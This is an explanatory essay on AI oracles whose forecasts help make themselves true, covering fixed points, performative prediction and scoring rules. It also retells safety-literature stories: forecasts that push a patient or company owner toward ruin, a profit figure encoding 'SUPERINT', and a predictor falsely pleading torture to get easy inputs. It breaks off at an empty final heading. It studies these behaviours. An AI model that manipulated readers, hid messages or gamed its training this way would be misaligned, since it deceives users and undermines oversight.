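# AI oracles whose answers manipulate readers into making them true

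## How can an answer make itself true?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. Many of the questions people most want to ask it are about the future, such as whether a company will survive, how an epidemic will develop, or who will win an election. The readers of such a forecast are often the people whose behaviour settles the outcome, so the forecast can help cause the event it describes or help prevent it. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if the oracle announced it. The choice of forecast then determines what happens, and if developers grade the oracle on whether its answers come true, it might learn to give answers that influence people in ways nobody asked for.

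Oracles are appealing because they seem safer than an AI that is free to act. If a very capable AI had that freedom and its designers got its goals slightly wrong, it would have great power to push the future toward those goals, and getting the goals right has proved harder than researchers expected. Restricting the system to answering questions takes away most of its means of acting. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which reviews methods for controlling an oracle, concludes that this limited kind of AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but "still remains potentially dangerous".

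More recent proposals try to limit an AI's goals as well as its means. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero divide agency into affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. An oracle in a box has few affordances but may still have goals. The group wants to keep affordances and goal-directedness low while letting intelligence grow. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the same design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor "disinterested" when its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its answers bring about. Such a predictor may forecast the effects of its own published answers, but it should never choose an answer for the sake of those effects. This distinction is clear enough as long as each question has one right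 answer.

### True, and still true once everyone has heard it

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how much money the startup raises and how hard everyone works.

The *baseline* is what would have happened if the oracle had given no answer. Heitzig sets it at a 0.4 chance of success. The *reaction function* f gives, for each answer p that the oracle might announce, the outcome f(p) that would follow. Here f(p) is the startup's chance of success in a world where the founder and her investors have heard p. An answer is *self-confirming* if it is true once people have read it and reacted to it, which in symbols is

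p = f(p).

Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f.

The founder's chances are 0.4 before she hears an answer. If the oracle announces 0.4, they fall to f(0.4), which is about 0.31 in Heitzig's example, because a lukewarm forecast loses her some money and effort. Correcting the answer to 0.31 would lower her chances to about 0.23, and correcting it again to 0.23 would lower them to 0.17, so announcing each number makes it too high.

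The problem hardly arises for predictions about nature. An astronomer can publish the date of a comet's return without moving the comet, so f is constant and the baseline is the only self-confirming answer. Forecasts about people can change what they predict, because people read them and may act on them. Machine-learning researchers study this effect under the name *performative prediction*.

### When a correct public prediction exists

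Social scientists debated this question long before anyone proposed AI oracles. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the phenomenon its usual name and illustrated it with a parable in which a false rumour that a bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their savings, making the bank insolvent within two days. Merton's term is narrower than "self-confirming answer" because it covers only beliefs that start out false. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued that if a forecaster adjusts a forecast for the public's reaction, the public will react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. He therefore thought that correct public forecasts of the economy were impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper from the same year, replied to this argument. Grunberg and Modigliani dealt with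 prices, while Simon dealt with elections, where a published forecast can draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. Both papers proved that at least one correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within bounds and the reaction is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the announcement changes slightly.

When the answer is a single number between 0 and 1 and f is continuous, a drawing can prove that some answer makes itself true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present this proof as a drawing exercise. A square has the announced value p along the bottom and the resulting outcome f(p) up the side, and the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the two are equal. The curve of f runs from the left edge to the right edge, so it starts on or above the diagonal and finishes on or below it. Because the curve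 has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point p = f(p). In symbols, f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

If the outcome can jump in response to a small change in the forecast, a forecast that makes itself true may not exist. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a stylised epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no forecast comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in realistic, otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically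 correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A self-confirming answer could exist without anyone ever finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in the 1954 argument has to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast.

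This obstacle now looks smaller. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn suitable forecasts by publishing predictions and observing what follows, without knowing f in advance or assuming that f is continuous. The forecaster may randomise, and forecasts need to match outcomes only on average. In the epidemic example, a forecaster who picked at random between 0.50 and 0.51 would see many cases about half the time, which is close to what the forecasts said. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass every test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. So it seems that a capable oracle could usually find an answer that remains accurate in this sense after publication, but that such accuracy is a weak reason to favour the answer.

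### Three answers to the founder's question

Continuity guarantees at least one self-confirming answer, but there may be several. The number depends a good deal on how listeners respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. If they hear that a road will be crowded, they stay away from it, so f falls as p rises, and a falling curve can meet the rising diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. With trackers, f rises as p rises and may meet the diagonal more than once. Merton's bank is an example. An announcement that it was sound would also have come true, since by Merton's account the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour.

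The startup's backers behave like trackers too. Heitzig chose a reaction function that meets the diagonal at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With the terms rearranged, it is

f(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

Putting some announcements into the formula gives the following chances of success.

| Oracle announces | Chance of success that follows |
|---|---|
| nothing (the baseline) | 0.400 |
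| 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.40 | 0.308 |
| 0.60 | 0.542 |
| 0.78 | 0.776 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 0.82 | 0.823 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.933 |

If the oracle announces 0.1, the founder's backers lose heart and her chance of success becomes 0.1. If it announces 0.9, they rally and her chance becomes 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 also comes true, but Heitzig calls it precarious because, as the neighbouring rows show, if the oracle announces a number slightly above or below 0.8, her chance ends up even further from 0.8 in the same direction.

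If an announcement misses a self-confirming answer by a small amount, the outcome misses it by roughly that amount times the slope of f at that answer. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so each round of announcing and correcting roughly halves the gap. At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79, and the gap shrinks by about a fifth each round. At 0.8 it is about 1.17, and the gap grows by about a sixth. A forecaster who starts at 0.82 and keeps revising the announcement to match the outcome will therefore drift up to 0.9. One who starts at 0.78 will drift down to 0.1, slowly at first.

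This instability matters mainly where somebody keeps updating the forecast. An oracle that answers 0.82 once is wrong by only 0.003. And 0.8 is an exact solution of p = f(p), like the other two. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) defended a similar point in *Reflexive Prediction* against the philosopher Roger Buck, who took their theorem to describe a series of falsified forecasts that gradually catches up with the public's response. The theorem shows only that a solution exists. A forecaster who knows f can solve the equation and announce 0.8 straight away, even though trial and correction would never settle there.

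Accuracy doesn't determine which of the three numbers the oracle should give, because each matches the chance of success that follows from announcing it. An oracle that reports 0.1 is as truthful as one that reports 0.9, although the founder would care a great deal about the difference. The oracle can't accurately report the baseline of 0.4 either, because it becomes false as soon as she hears it. The oracle could start from the baseline and keep correcting the number until it stops changing, which in this case gives 0.1. That rule is definite, but somebody has to choose it, and a founder might reasonably object to a procedure that lowers her company's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1 when 0.9 would have been equally accurate.

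The question "how likely is my startup to succeed?" doesn't determine which self-consistent answer the oracle should give. The choice has to depend on something else: the founder's wishes, a rule the designers wrote beforehand, or a quirk the system picked up in training. Heitzig worries about the last possibility, because a capable system could use any discretion it has to steer toward outcomes it happens to favour. Heitzig would remove that discretion by having the oracle report a set of values instead of a single number. The condition p = f(p) doesn't prevent such steering, because it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good.

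The standard tool for encouraging honest predictions is a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a prediction against the outcome. A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score when the prediction cannot affect the outcome. For example, the Brier score is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 gets the lowest expected penalty by saying 0.7. This guarantee requires that the true chance of rain stay the same whatever the forecaster says. Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy, in a 1956 paper on such rules, explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event. The founder's oracle violates that assumption. If it changes its report from 0.1 to 0.9, the true chance of success also moves from 0.1 to 0.9.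 An instruction to report its true belief therefore no longer singles out a number, because what it ought to believe depends on what it is about to report.

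## What happens in the stories?

The founder's oracle could choose among three accurate answers. Writers on AI safety have mostly used short stories to show what a far more capable oracle might do with a choice like that. Somebody asks a question, the oracle answers, and people's reactions make that answer, or the oracle's next ones, correct. In some stories people simply believe a forecast. In others the answer works as a clue to a plan, and in one the system begs for help. Some of the stories are much more plausible than others, so it would be a mistake to judge the worry by the strangest.

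### A warning from 2012

The worry goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He proposed making very capable AI safer by building it as a "tool" that works out which action would best serve a given goal, explains its result, and leaves people to decide what to do. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Google Maps doesn't try to trick drivers, and he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a more capable tool either.

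Forum users argued about the proposal in a thread headed *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*. One commenter thought oracles were dangerous because they tend to issue whichever prediction their model rates as most likely to be correct, and a sufficiently powerful oracle can also model the effect of issuing each prediction. The commenter concluded that such an oracle "issues powerfully self-fulfilling prophecies without regard for human values".

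Another commenter in the thread told a story about a patient who asks a very capable tool how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The tool answers that he won't get rid of it, that he will soon die in terrible pain, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient is so horrified that he takes his own life. His death is painful, as the tool forecast, and it also ends the disease without any spending on treatment.

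The commenter argued that speaking is a way of acting. If a tool can predict how a person will react to its report, a search for the cheapest cure can become a search for the cheapest combination of a cure and a way of reporting it.

Someone objected that the answer fails by the tool's own measure, because if the patient's death counts as getting rid of the disease, the tool was wrong to say that he wouldn't get rid of it. The storyteller replied that the builders might have asked for the cheapest technically correct answer. This doesn't quite remove the contradiction, but the story doesn't need the part about cost. An oracle graded only on whether its forecasts come true could tell the same patient that he will soon die in pain, and his reaction would make that true.

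Another participant thought that a real tool would work out its answer first and decide separately how to present it, so nothing would push it toward a presentation that makes the answer true. Karnofsky had described the same two steps, calculating and then summarising. All the stories in which an oracle picks its words for their effect assume that the steps are not separate and that, before answering, the system compares possible answers by what would happen if people read them.

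### Forecasts that people believe

The simplest story is about the stock market. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that somebody asks a highly trusted oracle where share prices are going. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. As with the founder's startup, more than one forecast would be accurate.

The oracle doesn't need many words to have this effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, discuss an oracle that can only pick its answer from a fixed list, such as a list of companies when asked whose shares will do best over the next week. They note that a forecast of a rise could fulfil itself by prompting investors to bid up the price. In their view, the worst questions for such an oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

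This can work even if some investors don't trust the oracle. Someone who thinks the forecast is nonsense may still buy if she expects other people to believe it. But a burst of buying doesn't improve a company's products or bring it customers, so the price may well fall again. A forecast about next week is probably much easier to make true this way than one about the next ten years.

Rubi and Johannes also point to two real prediction markets, where people bet on whether a particular person would find a research partner or a romantic partner. Readers might take a high probability as a sign that the person is desirable, and a low one as a sign of a hidden flaw. Either impression could affect whether potential partners get in touch, and so how the bet turns out. Rubi and Johannes raise this as a possibility but don't measure it.

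Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) also includes the stock market example. In the story, a forecasting system meant to maximise accuracy ends up interfering with the world in unintended ways.

In the stock stories it is clear which answers would come true, but this may not hold in general. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) warns that people have no idea where a self-confirming prediction might lie unless they understand the structure of the world very well. In a companion post, Armstrong gives three examples that are far from what anyone would expect. In each, the owner of a company that is worth $1 million and makes $100,000 a year asks a smart AI to predict next year's profit.

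Suppose the AI forecasts zero profit. The owner reasons that it must have foreseen some major problem that makes his work pointless, so he gives up, perhaps to start a company in a different field. The old company closes and makes no profit, so the forecast was correct. Yet there may never have been a problem to foresee, and without the forecast the company might have made its usual hundred thousand.

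A more stubborn owner might take the zero as a warning, look for the problem and fix it, or he might find nothing wrong and carry on. Either way, the forecast would be false. The AI can reliably give an accurate answer only if it can predict how the owner will react.

Milder reactions have milder results. Armstrong and O'Rourke ran an experiment with fictional companies whose profits respond to forecasts. Each company makes 70% of what it would have made if nobody had seen a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. Consider a company that would otherwise have made 6. If the oracle announces 6, the company makes

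0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8,

so the announcement was too low. The one self-confirming answer is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This is well above the baseline, but it is the only accurate answer, and an oracle has no choice to exploit. A forecast of zero would simply be wrong, because the company would still make 4.2. For zero to come true, the reader has to give up altogether.

Forecasts can also shape prices when they are unpublished and the system has no information about its readers. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Steven Byrnes (2021) describes a model that learns from a stock ticker while people secretly watch its predictions. When it keeps predicting that a price will rise, they decide that the stock is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up, but they do nothing when it keeps predicting a fall, because they dislike short selling (betting that a price will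 drop).

The model's predictions of a rise seldom turn out wrong, because the people watching it help make them come true, but its predictions of a fall often do. As it learns from these errors, it gradually stops predicting that any price will fall. Byrnes thought the setup was probably dangerous, though he couldn't think of a catastrophe it might cause that didn't sound far-fetched. The case is useful because the model drifts toward self-fulfilling forecasts without ever predicting how anyone will react to them. The drift happens because the people watching the model have distorted the record it learns from.

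### Forecasts that point to a plan

In the second of Armstrong's examples, the AI tells the same owner to expect a profit of ten million dollars, ten times what the company is worth. The owner decides that something strange is going on and goes through the company's projects carefully. Most are solid and dull, but one is very risky, with a huge possible reward. He sees no other way to make ten million, so he cancels the other projects and puts all the money into that one. With this funding the project takes off, and the forecast comes true.

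The forecast affects the owner's choice of project as well as his confidence. He asks himself what would have to happen for it to be right, and then makes that happen. The AI hasn't mentioned the risky project, but he can infer it because no other project would produce the predicted number.

This works only if the owner believes the forecast and also believes that it depends on what he does. He has to trust the forecast enough to stake his company on it. But if he thought the ten million would arrive whatever he did, he might leave his projects as they were and wait, and the forecast would fail.

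The gamble doesn't have to be a good bet either. When an outcome is uncertain, a forecast of a quantity can count as self-confirming if it equals the expected outcome. If the project has a one-in-ten chance of earning $100 million and otherwise earns nothing, its expected profit is $10 million, so the forecast would be right on average. But an owner who followed the clue would have a nine-in-ten chance of ending up with no profit and no other projects.

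In the third example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. If the owner splits the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and replaces each number with the letter at that place in the alphabet, he gets "SUPERINT".

| Digits | 19 | 21 | 16 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | S | U | P | E | R | I | N | T |

SUPERINT is short for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The owner takes the number as advice to build one. He builds it, and it earns him exactly the sum needed to make the forecast come true. Armstrong adds that bad things might happen afterwards.

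This is hard to take seriously as a description of what might happen to a small company. The owner has to notice that a profit forecast contains a message and decode it correctly. The fourteen digits can stand for forty different strings of letters, because a pair such as 19 could be S or could be A followed by I. He must then choose to follow the advice. The message names what to build but doesn't include instructions, which a company with profits of a hundred thousand dollars a year would badly need. Finally, the superintelligence has to make exactly the forecast profit, at least on average.

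Unlike the other two examples, Armstrong's shows that a single number can carry an instruction. People often imagine that an oracle is harmless if it can only output a number. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought it implausible that a single number could matter much, but was less sure about a long series of numbers. Rounding Armstrong's figure to the nearest million pounds would remove the word, leaving only the digits 192117 before the zeros. Rounding would not prevent the manipulation in the forecasts of zero and ten million, which work as round numbers.

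Armstrong also says that the AI in this story need not be malicious. If it were smart enough and had good enough models of the world, it might realise that giving this particular number would make it correct. The AI would not have to aim at creating a superintelligence, which would be a side effect of its search for an accurate number.

### A plea for zeros

In the stories so far, the system answers a question about the future and the answer comes true. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) instead describes a hypothetical system whose answer is almost certainly wrong but makes its later answers easy to get right.

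The developers hide part of a file and train the system to predict the missing part, much as a language model learns by guessing the next word. This is harmless enough while the files are fixed in advance, but it becomes a problem if the system's guesses can influence what it sees next. In this story, somebody is watching the guesses as they appear, and the system comes to believe that it can affect its own input by writing to the watcher.

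The system writes "Help I'm trapped in a GPU!" (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI systems) and adds that it will suffer horrible torture unless it receives the input 0. The watcher gives in and feeds it zeros. A long row of zeros is about the easiest input to predict, so from then on nearly all of the system's guesses are correct.

Byrnes shows why a system might do this by comparing two ways to complete a sentence that begins "Today, the EU passed a law". One continuation is about corn subsidies. The other is the plea followed by the zeros. The plea is a terrible guess about what the sentence really says, and the system ought to know that. But if the watcher complies, the guesses after the plea are very likely to be right, so a system that judges each continuation as a whole might prefer the one with the plea.

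A made-up example shows how the plea could raise the system's total accuracy. Suppose the system normally guesses half of the next words correctly, and the plea is ten words long, all of them wrong. The system has lost five correct guesses compared with usual. If the watcher is certain to comply, each zero gains back half a guess on average, so the system breaks even after ten zeros. If the watcher complies only one time in four, and the text otherwise continues as usual, it takes forty. With a long enough file, even a plea that was unlikely to work would be worthwhile for a system that added up its accuracy in this way.

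People disagree about whether training would ever produce a system that does this, and Byrnes himself offered the idea as brainstorming. He thought such a plea would be far more likely in the middle of a very confusing file, where the system could find no sensible ordinary continuation.

The plea is not strictly a self-confirming answer, because it never becomes true. The file contained no cry for help, and the watcher's reaction doesn't put one there. The system gains a more predictable future instead. It would have to give up accuracy now for accuracy later, while the AI that predicts a profit of zero needs to aim only for accuracy in its current answer.

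Byrnes tells a version in which the system doesn't plead with anyone. Researchers ask it to name a promising, under-explored material for solar cells. They immediately give it journal articles about whatever material it names, so that it can learn to answer more detailed questions later. Suppose articles about pyrite tend to be weird and implausible, while articles about hematite are clear and sensible. A system that takes the coming articles into account might name hematite because its articles would be easier to predict, even if pyrite were the better answer.

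The researchers are deceived only about the reason for the choice. They follow a routine they set up themselves, which happens to reward one answer over the other. This may be easier to believe than the plea, since the system only needs to learn that naming a material brings articles about it. It doesn't need to discover that someone is watching or work out how to frighten them. A commenter persuaded Byrnes that a system that reasoned consistently would not make this mistake, though Byrnes still thought that one relying on rough rules of thumb might.

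### What each story has to assume

The table sets out what has to be true about the system and its readers for each story to work.

| Story | How the text works | What the system must know | Wording it needs | What readers must believe or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock forecast | Believed forecast | That its forecast will move the price | "Up" or "down", or a name from a list | Enough traders trust it, or expect others to |
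| Secretly watched ticker | Believed forecast | Nothing about its readers | None; people read its expectations | Buyers act on its expectations and don't tell it |
| Dying patient | Believed forecast | That this patient will panic | A sentence or two | The patient feels certain that it is right |
| Profit of zero | Believed forecast | That this owner will give up | One round number | The owner thinks it has foreseen a problem |
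| Profit of ten million | Clue to a plan | Which project he will choose, and its expected return | One round number | He believes the number and thinks he must act |
| SUPERINT | Clue to a plan | That he will decode the message and succeed, and what profit will follow | A number exact to the penny | He follows advice hidden in a forecast |
| Trapped in a GPU | Plea with a threat | That someone is watching and may give in | Free text | The watcher thinks that it might be suffering |
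| Solar cell material | Trigger for a routine | Which articles will follow each answer | The name of a material | The researchers feed it the matching articles |

Of the stories in which an oracle chooses an answer for its effect, the stock forecast requires the least ability. An oracle can learn that people tend to buy what it recommends without knowing anything about individual investors. The stories about a clue require much more, because the oracle has to foresee several steps in a row, and a mistake at any of them makes the forecast false. The owner might choose the wrong project, or the right project might fail. A very capable system might still manage this, but it would probably learn to exploit the simple reactions long before it could plan the complicated ones.

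The need for trust also differs. A profit forecast influences the owner only if he thinks the AI is good at forecasting, so a long record of accurate answers gives the system more power over him. The watcher can think the system is bad at predicting and still feel sorry for it, or feel worried enough to do as it asks. A user who has learned to ignore an unreliable system's forecasts can therefore still be swayed by its plea.

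In most of the stories, the system only has to favour answers that raise its score, either on the current answer or on later ones. The watched stock model only corrects its errors. None of the systems has to be malicious. Harm to the owner, the patient or the watcher affects the choice only where it happens to make a prediction come true.

Only the plea clearly requires a false statement. The system would claim to face torture, whether or not it did, because of how the watcher would respond. Whether the answer about the dying patient is false depends on whether a disease counts as gone when the patient dies. The stock and profit forecasts are accurate, at least on average, by the time anyone can check them, so a reviewer who compared them with the results would find nothing wrong.

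The forecast of zero is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep an oracle safe by requiring it to tell the truth. The owner closes his company because he believes it is doomed, though it might have done well. But he drew that conclusion himself from a number that turned out to be correct, and the AI never told him that anything was wrong with the company. Whether leading him to that belief counts as manipulation depends on how one defines the word.

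## Can a self-confirming prediction be arbitrarily bad?

The owner who read a forecast of zero profit closed a company that might otherwise have made $100,000 that year. Armstrong argues that the damage could in principle be far larger, because accuracy alone doesn't limit how far a self-confirming answer can be from the baseline. He supports this with a simple example in *Predicting perverse donors*, the post that also contains the profit forecasts.

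### The perverse donor

A donor is willing to give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict how much it will receive. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of £0.

Suppose the charity gets its prediction from an oracle. The baseline is £1,000,000, but if the oracle predicts that, the charity receives £999,999, and if it predicts £999,999, the charity receives £999,998. Every prediction above zero is too high. The only accurate prediction is £0, because the donor can't give less than that, and making that prediction costs the charity £1,000,000.

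If the donor instead adds £1 to the predicted amount, up to the same maximum, every prediction except £2,000,000 is too low. With that prediction, the charity receives twice the original cheque.

| Prediction | Donor who subtracts £1 gives | Donor who adds £1 gives |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | £1 |
| £1 | £0 | £2 |
| £1,000,000 | £999,999 | £1,000,001 |
| £1,999,999 | £1,999,998 | £2,000,000 |
| £2,000,000 | £1,999,999 | £2,000,000 |

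The argument assumes that developers judge the oracle only on accuracy, and that the donor hears the prediction before settling the amount. An accurate answer p must then satisfy p = f(p), where f(p) is the amount the donor gives after hearing p. The amount the donor originally planned to give doesn't appear in that equation, and it may have no effect on how the donor responds to predictions. So the only accurate answer can be at either end of the range, whatever the original plan was.

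If the donor subtracts a penny or £100 from the predicted donation instead of £1, £0 is still the only accurate prediction. The amount subtracted only affects how quickly a forecaster who keeps correcting the prediction gets there. Starting from £1,000,000, it takes a million rounds at £1 a time and ten thousand at £100. Armstrong also imagines a donor who is a regulator and can fine the charity. The result can then be negative, and if this donor subtracts £1, the only accurate prediction is the largest possible fine. The fine must have a limit for any prediction to be accurate, because otherwise every prediction would be £1 too high.

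A commenter asked what made the charity's number a prediction at all, arguing that the charity should name the highest figure and collect £1,999,999. Armstrong agreed that this is the obvious choice for anyone who wants the money. But his example is about a predictor rewarded for accuracy, which would pass up nearly two million pounds to avoid an error of one pound.

He links the donor to a similar puzzle about games, *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches*. Two players each name a sum between £0 and £1,000,000. Both receive the lower sum, and whoever named the higher one pays the other 2p. If both plan to name £1,000,000, either can gain a penny by naming £999,999.99 instead. The same reasoning applies to every shared sum above £0. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither player would gain by changing alone, is for both to name £0.

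An incentive of 2p therefore costs each player a million pounds, and a higher ceiling could make the loss arbitrarily large. The post's advice is to ignore the equilibrium and name £1,000,000 or a penny less. People can do that because they see that the equilibrium is absurd, but training an oracle only for accuracy would not discourage it from going all the way down to £0.

### When no answer is exactly right

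For some donors, no prediction the oracle makes can be accurate. Suppose the donor who adds £1 to the predicted gift gives nothing to a charity that predicts more than £1,999,999. Predictions up to that figure are £1 too low, and higher predictions are too high by their full amount. The proof that a self-confirming answer exists doesn't apply here, because the gift drops from £2,000,000 to nothing as the prediction passes £1,999,999.

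As in the epidemic example, a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing its forecast at random. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved that random mixtures of forecasts can come arbitrarily close to stable, however people react. A mixture is stable if no single forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed. With this donor, the oracle could announce £1,999,999 nearly every time and a penny more about once in two million times. Its predictions would be right on average but still about a million pounds above the original cheque.

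One commenter pointed out that the donor gives whole pennies, so the donor's reaction isn't continuous. Armstrong replied that the continuous function is a model of a discrete reality. Unless the outcome changes extremely fast with the prediction, the discrete version will still have an answer that is very nearly self-confirming.

Another commenter noted that when no prediction is exactly right, some still miss by less than others, so the oracle can still choose between them by accuracy. The same commenter then described a donor who adds £1 to any prediction below a million and subtracts £1 from any other. Every prediction then misses by exactly £1, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.

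Accepting looser predictions, such as any within £1 of the truth, isn't necessarily better. With the original donor, every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 then passes. Their average is £1,000,000, which matches the donor's first cheque, but Armstrong says this is a coincidence. If the first cheque had been for £50,000, the average would still be £1,000,000.

A slightly different donor could also change the average. If the donor subtracts £1 from predictions above £1,900,000 and £2 from the rest, nearly all the acceptable predictions are in the top £100,000 of the range, and they average about £1,950,000. Looser standards make more answers acceptable, but they don't favour those near the baseline.

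### What the argument proves

For any outcome q in the range, some reaction function f makes q the only self-confirming prediction. For example, if readers bring about q whatever prediction p they hear, then f(p) = q for every p, and only q confirms itself.

The donor example shows that the accurate answer can be extreme even when every other answer is almost accurate. The same construction works for any q. If readers move the outcome £1 from the announced value toward q, or all the way to q if it is closer, then no announcement is wrong by more than £1, but only q is exactly right. An oracle's excellent record on published forecasts is therefore no evidence that its answers are close to what would have happened without them. A commenter complained that any arbitrary scenario can be arbitrarily bad, and wondered why this one deserved special mention. The complaint would be fair if readers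 who ignore the forecast were the only example, but the donor example is less obvious.

However, the donor reacts strongly to the forecast, and the reaction looks small only when the gift is compared with the prediction. If the oracle predicts £1,500,000, the donor gives £1,499,999, which is nearly £500,000 more than the original cheque. The donor follows the forecast almost exactly, whatever it is, and the missing pound only determines which way the forecast drifts. The proof doesn't show that real people follow forecasts this closely.

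### A limit when reactions are weaker

How far a self-confirming answer can be from the baseline depends on how closely people follow the forecast. Suppose the outcome never changes by more than L times the change in the answer, so that for any two answers p and q

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q|.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that if L is below 1, there is exactly one self-confirming answer, p\*. If the oracle announces the baseline b, the outcome becomes f(b), a shift of |f(b) − b|.

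The distance from p\* to b can't be greater than the distance from p\* to f(b) plus the distance from f(b) to b:

|p\* − b| ≤ |p\* − f(b)| + |f(b) − b|.

Since p\* equals f(p\*), the first distance on the right is |f(p\*) − f(b)|, which is at most L|p\* − b|. Therefore

|p\* − b| ≤ L|p\* − b| + |f(b) − b|,

and moving the L term to the left and dividing by 1 − L gives

|p\* − b| ≤ |f(b) − b| / (1 − L).

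Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same inequality for any announcement, and the baseline is one case of it.

Suppose announcing the baseline shifts the outcome by 2. With L = 0.5, the self-confirming answer is within 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 of the baseline. With L = 0.9, it is guaranteed only to be within 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, because the corrections shrink more slowly. The first correction is 2, the next is at most 1.8, the one after that is at most 1.62, and together they can add up to 20.

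Armstrong and O'Rorke's fictional company would make 6 if the oracle announced nothing and 7.8 if it announced 6, and L is 0.6. The self-confirming prediction can therefore be at most (7.8 − 6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4.5 away from the baseline of 6. It is 10.5, exactly at that limit.

The perverse donor has L = 1, so 1 − L is zero and there is no limit. But a small change in the donor's behaviour makes a large difference to the charity. Suppose the donor still gives £999,999 when the oracle predicts £1,000,000, but changes the gift by only 99p for each £1 change in the prediction. The self-confirming answer is then £999,900, just £100 below the cheque. For it to fall to £0, the donor would have to change the gift by at least 99.9999p for each £1.

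An extreme answer can also come from a large initial shift. If a donor takes offence at any prediction and gives nothing, L = 0 but the shift is a million pounds. So the limit is tight only if announcing the baseline changes little and people respond fairly weakly to changes in the forecast.

In the discussion under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a co-author suggested that a case with only one self-confirming answer is "probably also safer". This seems right when L is well below 1, because the distance is then limited too. But the perverse donor case also has only one self-confirming answer, and that answer is the worst in the range for the charity.

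When L is only a little above 1, self-confirming answers can already be far apart. The reaction function for the founder's startup is never steeper than about 1.33, yet forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true.

Self-confirming answers may be hard to find when a forecast consists of many numbers. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that the difficulty changes sharply at L = 1 in a simple class of problems. When L is below 1, repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to a self-confirming answer, but when L is just above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient method. This difficulty may protect people from some extreme answers, but not reliably, because the result is about the hardest cases and Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty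 by allowing forecasts to be random.

A bigger problem is that many real reactions have no finite L. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. A tiny change in the forecast can therefore have a large effect, and no fixed multiple of the change limits that effect.

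L is hard to define for free text because the formula needs a distance between answers. If that distance is the number of words that differ, "buy" and "sell" are very close together, though they lead readers to do opposite things. Long numbers have a similar problem, since adding a penny to the SUPERINT forecast would spoil its last letter. Measuring distance by how differently readers react would require knowing their reactions in advance. It is also unclear what announcing the baseline would mean, since a writer could describe the same future in thousands of ways, some much more alarming than others.

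### Two senses of "bad"

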